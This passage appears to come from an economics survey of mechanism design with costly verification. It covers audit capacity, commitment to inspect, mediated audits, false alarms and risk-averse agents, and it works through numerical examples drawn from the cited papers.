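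*Costly Verification in Collective Decisions* (Erlanson and Kleiner, 2020) applies the same incentive condition to a principal who must decide whether to adopt a policy. Agents can vote for or against the policy, or make a specific claim about its value. The principal gives each plain vote a fixed weight and counts each specific claim at its stated value minus the cost of checking it. The principal checks a claim only if it changes the decision.

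For two agents, Erlanson and Kleiner give a formula for the weights. Suppose a supporter's information is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1 to the principal, and a check costs 0.08. A plain vote in favour then counts as 0.32, and supporters whose information is worth less than 0.40 just vote. A supporter whose information is worth 0.90 makes a specific claim, which counts as 0.82. If a check costs 0.18, a plain vote counts as 0.42, and supporters make specific claims only when their information is worth more than 0.60.

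P₀ explains why a range of weak supporters gets the same weight. Suppose only the very weakest type had the lowest chance of getting its way. Raising that chance slightly would affect the decision for almost nobody, but it would let the principal check every other claim less often. The principal should therefore keep raising it until a sizeable group shares the lowest chance. The authors suggest that the European Commission could credit every merger with a preset efficiency gain, without requiring documents, and verify larger claims only when they would decide the case.

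Weak candidates need a larger rent when penalties are limited. In Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2017), *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties*, the principal checks the winner after awarding a prize and can take back only part of its value from a liar. When there are many candidates, the best rule shortlists everyone above a threshold and some of those below it, then draws the winner at random from the shortlist. If a detected liar could keep 30% of the prize, a weak candidate would need at least 30% of a strong candidate's chance of winning to have no reason to lie.

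### A fixed number of audits

Many authorities have a fixed staff of auditors and can't do extra audits when suspicious reports arrive. *Optimal allocations with capacity constrained verification* (Erlanson and Kleiner, 2024) studies a principal who has more objects to give away than audits it can carry out. Its example is work permits for skilled immigrants.

Suppose there are 200 applicants, 100 permits and 40 audits, and the weakest applicant gets a permit with probability P₀. A claim that succeeds with probability P(t) must then be audited with probability at least P(t) − P₀. Across all applicants, that requires at least 100 − 200P₀ audits. Only 40 are available, so the weakest applicant must have at least a 30% chance of a permit.

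The principal provides this chance through a lottery. Permits go first to applicants with strong claims, as judged by two cutoffs. An applicant whose claim is above the higher cutoff gets a permit if the claim is among the 100 best, and an applicant whose claim is between the cutoffs gets one if it is among the 40 best. The principal audits 40 of these winners at random, or all of them if there are fewer than 40, and raffles off the remaining permits.

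This works only if applicants don't know too much about each other. If a weak applicant learned that more than 100 rivals were above the higher cutoff, nothing would be left for the lottery, and lying would be the applicant's only chance. Erlanson and Kleiner's voting rule doesn't have this weakness, because under it honesty is a best response whatever the others report.

Brzustowski and Erlanson (2024), in *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity*, let the principal give each agent any amount of a good, such as free carbon permits. Each agent wants as much as possible, and the principal has an ideal amount for each. An agent who asks for less than a cutoff gets the cutoff amount and no audit. Anyone who asks for more may face an audit, and gets exactly the requested amount if the audit confirms the claim. An unaudited agent gets

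cutoff ÷ (1 − audit probability)

or less than the request, if the audits are too few to make the two equal. Any lie above the cutoff is then worth exactly the cutoff on average. If some lie were worth less, the principal could audit that claim less often or give honest agents who make it more.

In an example with two agents, one audit and ideal amounts spread evenly between 0 and 1, the cutoff is about 0.16. An agent whose claim is audited half the time gets 0.32 if the audit goes to the other agent. An honest agent therefore benefits from being audited.

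With very many agents, the number of high claims becomes predictable, and a fixed staff does as well as a budget that pays for each audit separately. The difference matters mainly for small groups, where several agents may make high claims at once.

The rule for dividing a good also affects how many audits the principal needs. In Ertemel (2026), *An Enforcement Foundation for Constrained Equal Awards*, claimants share an estate that is too small to pay everyone's largest possible claim. Each has a certified claim and may have a further one that needs an audit. Suppose the estate is 3, and each of two claimants has a certified claim of 1 but may assert a total of 3. A claimant caught lying pays a fine of 1.

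Suppose two claimants are dividing 3 units of money, and one claims 3 while the other claims 1. Proportional division gives them 2.25 and 0.75. Constrained equal awards, a rule that gives everyone the same amount up to their claim, gives them 2 and 1. If the first claimant is really owed only 1, they would get 1 by being honest. To deter the lie, the authority has to audit the claim of 3 with probability 56% under the proportional rule and 50% under equal awards. Ertemel proves that equal awards need the fewest audits of any rule that treats equal claims equally, never pays more than a claim and leaves no money unused while claims remain unpaid.

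### Future decisions as a penalty

In a repeated relationship, the principal can also reward or punish an agent through later decisions. In *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors*, Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet (2025) consider a planner who gives a resource to one of several agents in every round, without money and without knowing how often each agent needs it. An audit comes only after the winner has used the resource, so the planner can't take it back and can only treat that agent less favourably later.

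The total welfare lost under their contract doesn't grow with the number of rounds, and the expected number of audits grows only with the logarithm of that number. Each tenfold increase in rounds adds the same number of audits. To keep agents honest, the planner has to estimate how often each would win if they told the truth. It adapts its audits as the rounds go on and lets agents flag biased estimates. Nearly all the other models in this section assume that the principal already knows how common each type is.

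A planner with a changing queue of applicants can audit even more selectively. *Dynamic Mechanism Design without Monetary Transfers* (2026) finds that the planner should audit only the applicant with the highest claim, and only when about to give that applicant the good.

### Agents who partly agree with the principal

A division manager may want a larger budget than headquarters would choose, but not an unlimited one. Halac and Yared (2016), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification*, study this kind of agent in a model with no payments, where the principal either audits for certain or not at all. When audits are cheap enough, the best rule is a spending limit with an escape clause. The manager can spend freely up to the limit, or request an audit and receive the efficient amount if that amount is far enough above the limit. The manager's rent is the freedom to spend a little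 more than headquarters would choose while staying within the limit. Auditing everyone is never optimal, however cheap the audits are.

Partial agreement can also replace some audits. Suppose a manager always wants 10 more than the efficient amount, and dislikes getting too much as much as getting too little. A manager who needs 100 would like 110, and would rather get 100 after an audit than more than 120 without one. An unaudited budget of 150 therefore tempts only managers who need more than 130.

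When audits are more expensive, this lets headquarters instead audit only the managers in the middle and leave the highest budgets unaudited. Headquarters saves the cost of auditing the largest projects, and the audits in the middle still stop managers with small projects from asking for slightly more. But the unaudited budgets must then be well above the efficient amounts, or managers in the middle would take one of them instead of requesting an audit. Halac and Yared show that the savings on audits can outweigh this overspending.

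## Audits that cannot be promised or that make mistakes

The contracts described so far rely on the principal's promise to carry out audits even though it expects them to find nothing. Without that promise, some agents will lie.

### The inspection game

Suppose each agent owns either 1 or 3, with equal probability, and an audit costs 0.5. The principal charges 1 to those who report 1 and 2 to those who report 3, and it takes everything from a liar it catches. It can commit to these charges, but it decides whether to audit only after seeing the report.

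If all rich agents told the truth, the principal would never audit, so they would do better by reporting 1. If they all lied, half of the low reports would be false, so the principal would audit every low report, and the liars would do much worse than if they had told the truth. In equilibrium, rich agents therefore lie some of the time and the principal audits some of the low reports, each at the rate that leaves the other indifferent.

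- An honest rich agent keeps 1, while a liar keeps 2 if there is no audit and nothing otherwise. The two are equally good when the principal audits half of the low reports.
- An audit recovers an extra 2 from a liar and costs 0.5, so it pays for itself when a quarter of the low reports are false. That happens when one rich agent in three lies.

The principal makes 1.33 per agent on average. If it could promise the same audits, everyone would be honest and it would make 1.375. Rich agents keep 1 on average either way, so the 0.04 difference is what the principal spends auditing liars.

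The principal can earn more by charging more than 2. A higher charge makes lying more tempting, so the principal has to audit more often, but the share of rich agents who lie stays at a third because it depends only on what an audit costs and recovers. As the charge approaches 3, the principal audits almost every low report, the rent disappears and profit approaches 1.67, compared with 1.75 under a binding promise to audit every low report.

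### What happens to the rent

Jennifer Reinganum and Louis Wilde studied a tax authority in this position in 1986, in *Equilibrium Verification and Reporting Policies in a Model of Tax Compliance*. Incomes in their model can take any value in a range. In equilibrium, every taxpayer understates their income, and the authority audits low reports more often than high ones. It is willing to audit because each taxpayer hides just enough to make an audit worth its cost. For example, if the tax rate is 30%, a detected evader pays twice the evaded tax, and an audit costs 60, everyone hides 100 of income. Taxpayers' rent is what they save on average by underreporting, and the richest save the most because they face the fewest audits.

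In that model the tax rate is fixed. *Auditing Without Commitment* (Khalil, 1997) studies a buyer who can choose the contract terms but can't commit to auditing a supplier's costs. The supplier earns no information rent whether its costs are high or low, and the buyer audits more often than it would with commitment. The buyer also orders more from a high-cost supplier than it would if it knew the costs. It trades efficiency against cheating, whereas the buyer in the standard procurement model trades efficiency against rent.

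Pollrich (2017), in *Mediated audits*, shows that the buyer can do better by using a mediator. In the random-audit contract, some low-cost suppliers lie, escape an audit and produce the smaller quantity meant for high-cost ones, which wastes gains from trade. With mediation, the supplier reports its cost confidentially to the mediator, who picks a contract at random with odds that depend on the report. The buyer sees only the contract. One contract comes with a recommendation to audit, and the mediator gives it to just enough low-cost suppliers to make the audit worthwhile for the buyer. These suppliers pay the penalty even though they told the mediator the truth, but honesty is still their best choice because lying would make that contract more likely.

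In the surplus example with a charge of 2, a mediator could send 60% of the poor agents and 20% of the rich ones to an audit. An honest rich agent then keeps 1 with probability 0.8, and one who lies to the mediator keeps 2 with probability 0.4. Both expect to keep 0.8, so lying gains nothing. The principal makes 1.40, even more than with promised audits, because rich agents now pay 2.2 on average. With a charge of 3, the mediator doesn't increase what the principal makes.

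| Arrangement | Spent on audits | Average rent | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge of 2, audits promised | 0.125 | 0.50 | 1.375 |
| Charge of 2, no promise | 0.167 | 0.50 | 1.333 |
| Charge of 2, mediator | 0.200 | 0.40 | 1.400 |
| Charge of 3, no promise | 0.333 | 0 | 1.667 |
| Charge of 3, audits promised | 0.250 | 0 | 1.750 |

Even with a mediator, a buyer who cannot commit to audits needs a larger penalty to make them worthwhile than one who can. In an example from the working-paper version, Pollrich's *Mediated Audits* (2015), suppliers have unit costs of 1 or 2 with equal probability and an audit costs 0.01. A buyer who could commit would use audits if the penalty exceeded 0.01, but without commitment the penalty has to exceed about 0.076. The low-cost supplier still keeps a rent until the penalty reaches 0.124.

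### Making oneself audit

Ahmadzadeh distinguishes between a pollution regulator promising which limits it will set and promising how often it will inspect. The US Environmental Protection Agency can commit to limits more easily than to inspections, because federal law fixes its standards while Congress decides its enforcement budget every year.

A regulator that can commit only to limits can force itself to inspect by announcing an impossibly strict limit for any firm in the group due for inspection that it does not inspect. Without an inspection, the firm would shut down and the regulator would get nothing, so the regulator prefers to inspect.

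The same device works in the surplus example. The principal commits to refunding a low reporter's payment of 1 unless it audits that person. It then earns 0.5 after costs if it audits and nothing if it doesn't, so it audits every low report. Rich agents therefore have no reason to lie, and profit is 1.75, the same as with full commitment.

In Ahmadzadeh's model, a regulator that cannot commit to inspections in advance does not inspect at random. It would randomise only if inspecting and not inspecting were equally good for it, but then it would lose nothing by always inspecting, and constant inspection leaves less rent to the cleaner firms. Only the cleanest firms, which face no inspection, still earn a rent. Firms in the middle get exactly the limit the regulator prefers and no rent, instead of the looser limit they would get for passing if the regulator could commit.

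If the regulator can commit only to inspections, it does no better and sometimes worse. It may have to inspect some dirty firms that it would otherwise have shut out, because it would be tempted to loosen the limit for them. Ahmadzadeh's example is the pilot phase of the European Union's emissions trading system, from 2005 to 2007. Accredited auditors checked emissions strictly, but governments gave away so many allowances that the carbon price fell to almost zero. When inspections are cheap enough, the regulator needs to make only a much weaker promise, to inspect any firm that asks.

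Audit refunds are harder to make credible. The principal will audit only if it would lose more by skipping the audit than by carrying it out and paying the refund. The cap y + τ limits both what the principal can forfeit and what it can refund, so the refund must be below the cap by at least the cost of an audit. The full refunds in Border and Sobel's contracts would therefore not be credible.

Random audits may be easier to preserve when the principal can't commit to them. Strausz's *Mitigating Non-Contractibility with Interim Randomization* shows that a principal who can't contract on audits gains from tying the contract to a random signal revealed partway through. In the surplus problem, a public draw could select the reports for which the principal forfeits the payment unless it audits, so the principal would never have to randomise by itself.

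Lenders' inability to commit to audits helps to explain the use of debt. *Optimal Debt Contracts Under Costly Enforcement*, by Hvide and Leite, starts from Townsend's model but lets the lender choose whether to monitor, possibly at random, after the borrower has made an offer. Debt is still the best contract. Some borrowers default although they could pay, and lenders are sometimes lenient, which Hvide and Leite say fits the evidence from credit markets. This is a better defence of the debt contract than ruling out random audits by assumption.

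### Borrowing commitment from others

Nahum Melumad and Mookherjee (1989), in *Delegation as Commitment*, show that a government that cannot fully commit to an audit policy can do as well as one that can, by putting a manager in charge of tax audits and basing the manager's pay only on totals that the public can observe. The government would do worse if it kept control of the audits and committed to the same totals.

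The auditor must also be hard to bribe. Khalil and Lawarree (2006), in *Incentives for Corruptible Auditors in the Absence of Commitment*, find that an auditor whose independence is easily compromised can be useless, even with very stiff penalties for fraud. This gives the principal a reason to hire an outside auditor.

Repetition can also make a promise to audit credible. Suppose the principal meets one new agent in each period and charges 3 for a high report. Keeping a promise to audit every low report earns 0.083 more per period than the inspection game, and breaking it saves 0.5 once. The promise is worth keeping if all future periods together matter at least six times as much to the principal as the present one. Later agents must also be able to see whether the principal audited. Reputation therefore supports a rule to audit every low report better than a rule to audit a random half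 of them, because agents can check the first rule case by case but the second only from the long-run average.

### False alarms

The threat to seize everything has cost the principal nothing so far because audits never failed an honest agent. It becomes costly when audits make mistakes. In the three-wealth contract, an agent who owns 2 and reports it is audited with probability 0.2 and gets the 2 back after passing. If one audit in ten wrongly fails this agent, the average refund drops from 0.40 to 0.36, and the agent would rather report 1. To restore honesty, the principal has to audit 22% of reports of 2 instead of 20%.

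David Baron and David Besanko allowed for such errors in their 1984 model of a regulated firm. An audit shows the firm's realised cost, which depends partly on luck, so a low figure suggests that the firm exaggerated its expected cost but doesn't prove it. They concluded that the regulator should impose either the largest possible penalty or none. The reason, according to Pollrich (2015) in *The Maximum Punishment Principle and Precision of Audits under Limited Commitment*, is that a regulator that wants less deterrence can save money by auditing less often but saves nothing by reducing the penalty. Errors hurt a regulator that can commit to an audit policy because they let some liars escape and force it to pay honest firms more to make up for undeserved penalties.

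When the buyer cannot commit to auditing, false alarms can be useful. If an audit costs 0.01 and the penalty is 0.05, the buyer would never use a perfect audit, because the penalty is below 0.076. But if audits wrongly show one in five high-cost suppliers to be lying, an audit brings in 0.01 on average even when every supplier is honest. This exactly covers its cost, so the buyer is willing to carry it out. High-cost suppliers receive a higher price in compensation, and the buyer's profit rises by up to 0.015. A perfect audit would work just as well if the penalty were flexible enough to charge an honest supplier 0.01 for each audit.

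Haubrich (1995), in *Imperfect State Verification and Financial Contracting*, reached the much harsher conclusion that false alarms make most imperfect audits worthless. In his model, a lender can pay for a signal about the borrower's income, and repayments depend only on the borrower's report and the signal. If every signal has some chance of occurring when income is at its lowest, the lender can never collect more on average than that lowest income.

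Suppose again that agents own 1 or 3, and that the audit is right 99% of the time. Since the audit may wrongly show that an agent who owns 1 owns 3, the contract can't require more than 1 from an agent who reports 1, whatever the audit shows. A rich agent who reports 1 therefore loses at most 1, so the principal can't charge an honest rich agent more than 1 either.

An audit that misses half of all liars but never accuses the poor is much more valuable. An accusation proves that the agent owns 3, so the principal can take all of it. If the principal audits every low report at a cost of 0.5, a liar loses 2 on average. The principal can therefore charge rich agents 2 and make 1.25, compared with 1 without audits. David Blackwell's criterion, the usual way to rank signals by how informative they are, doesn't show which audits are valuable here, because a more informative signal can still be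 worthless.

Haubrich's result depends on penalties being fixed sums that the poorest agent could pay. If a court could seize whatever it found, a false alarm would cost a poor agent 1 and a correct alarm would cost a liar 3, so an audit that is right 99% of the time would be useful again. Haubrich suggests that the exceptions may be the realistic cases, since a very profitable entrepreneur can hardly appear destitute. He also proposes two-stage audits, in which an imperfect signal narrows the range before a perfect check.

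### Noisy information and missed lies

The agent's own information may be noisy too. *Optimal Allocation with Noisy Inspection* (Khalfan, 2023) models a firm deciding whether to hire an applicant who has only a rough idea of how productive they will be. An interview costs the firm money but reveals the applicant's true value, and the firm can't pay the applicant to be honest. A poor result after a confident application may be bad luck, so it doesn't prove that the applicant lied.

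Unless the firm does best by treating all applicants alike, it interviews everyone who reports good prospects and hires those whose value is above a threshold. Applicants who report poor prospects get no interview but have a small chance of being hired. This chance is their rent, and it equals the chance that an applicant on the line between good and poor prospects would pass the interview. If that applicant would pass 15% of the time, everyone below the line has a 15% chance of getting the job.

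To keep weak applicants' chance of an interview low, the firm sets the bar so high that it turns away some applicants it would profit from hiring. A firm that can't commit to rejecting profitable applicants has to lower the bar, which gives weak applicants a better chance of an interview and so raises the rent it owes them. With no commitment at all, reports convey nothing and the firm treats every applicant the same. Khalfan adds that similar results hold when the interview is noisy.

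Ball and Kattwinkel (2025), in *Probabilistic verification in mechanism design*, study tests that honest agents always pass and liars sometimes pass. Their main example is a seller who offers different prices to different groups of buyers and can check only imperfectly which group a buyer belongs to. The buyer can always walk away, so the worst penalty for failing the test is leaving without the good. If penalties were unlimited, a test that honest buyers never fail would be almost as good as a perfect one.

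Let α(ξ|θ) be the probability that a buyer with value θ passes as one with value ξ, and q(ξ) the quantity that buyers with value ξ receive. In the contract that earns the seller the most,

rent of type θ = ∫ α(ξ|θ) q(ξ) dξ, taken from the lowest possible value to ξ = θ

Without a test, α is always 1 and the formula is the standard one for a seller, which corresponds to the rent formula in procurement. A test reduces each contribution to the rent by the probability that the test would catch the lie.

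Suppose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the good costs nothing to make, and α = exp(−λ|θ − ξ|), where a larger λ means a more precise test. The formulas then give these results.

| Precision λ | Chance of passing with a lie of 0.1 | Buyers served | Lowest price | Highest price | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no test) | 100% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 82% | 64% | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.296 |
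| 10 | 37% | 90% | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.415 |
| Perfect test | 0 | 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.500 |

The results change gradually from one extreme to the other, without the sudden collapse in Haubrich's model, because the test never fails an honest buyer. The seller has to worry most about small lies, because the test rarely catches them, whereas in the surplus problem small lies are not worth the risk.

### Agents who dislike gambling

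Agents who dislike risk are easier to deter. Suppose an agent in the earlier inspection game, with a charge of 2, values money at its square root. An honest rich agent keeps 1, which is worth 1 to him, while a liar who escapes an audit keeps 2, which is worth only 1.41. The principal therefore needs to audit just 29% of low reports instead of half.

This raises the principal's profit from 1.375 to 1.43 if the principal can promise to audit. Without that promise, profit stays at 1.33, because the principal still audits only if a quarter of the low reports are false, and so one rich agent in three still lies.

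Risk aversion also makes audit refunds more expensive, but Mookherjee and Png's case for random audits and rewards applies to risk-averse agents. In their model, the principal can insure agents as well as tax them.

A small reward is still worthwhile because it costs almost nothing. Suppose an honest agent keeps 1 on average and is audited half of the time. If they keep 1.1 after an audit and 0.9 without one, the gamble is worth as much to them as 0.997 for certain. A liar who escapes the audit gets only 0.9, so the full reduction of 0.1 deters lying. The cost rises quickly as the reward grows. Keeping 1.5 or 0.5 is worth only 0.93 for certain, and keeping 2 or nothing is worth 0.50. This fits Border and Sobel's advice against full refunds for risk-averse agents.

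Random audits survive too, because honest agents still have something to lose by lying, and risk aversion makes that threat stronger.

Mookherjee and Png also stated that their results extend to audits with small errors. This seems to contradict Haubrich, whose lender never makes a net payment to the borrower. But Mookherjee and Png's principal can pay agents who have had bad luck, and even an audit that makes mistakes can help the principal decide whom to pay.

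Their results assume commitment. *Contracting under Ex Post Moral Hazard and Non-Commitment* examines an insurer that can't promise to audit claims from customers who may misstate the size of a loss. The customers sometimes lie, and the best policy pays more than the loss when it is large and, on average, less than the loss when it is small. Matthias Lang and Achim Wambach, whose 2013 work Pollrich cites, found that an insurer may prefer not to commit, because uncertainty about its audits discourages fraud.
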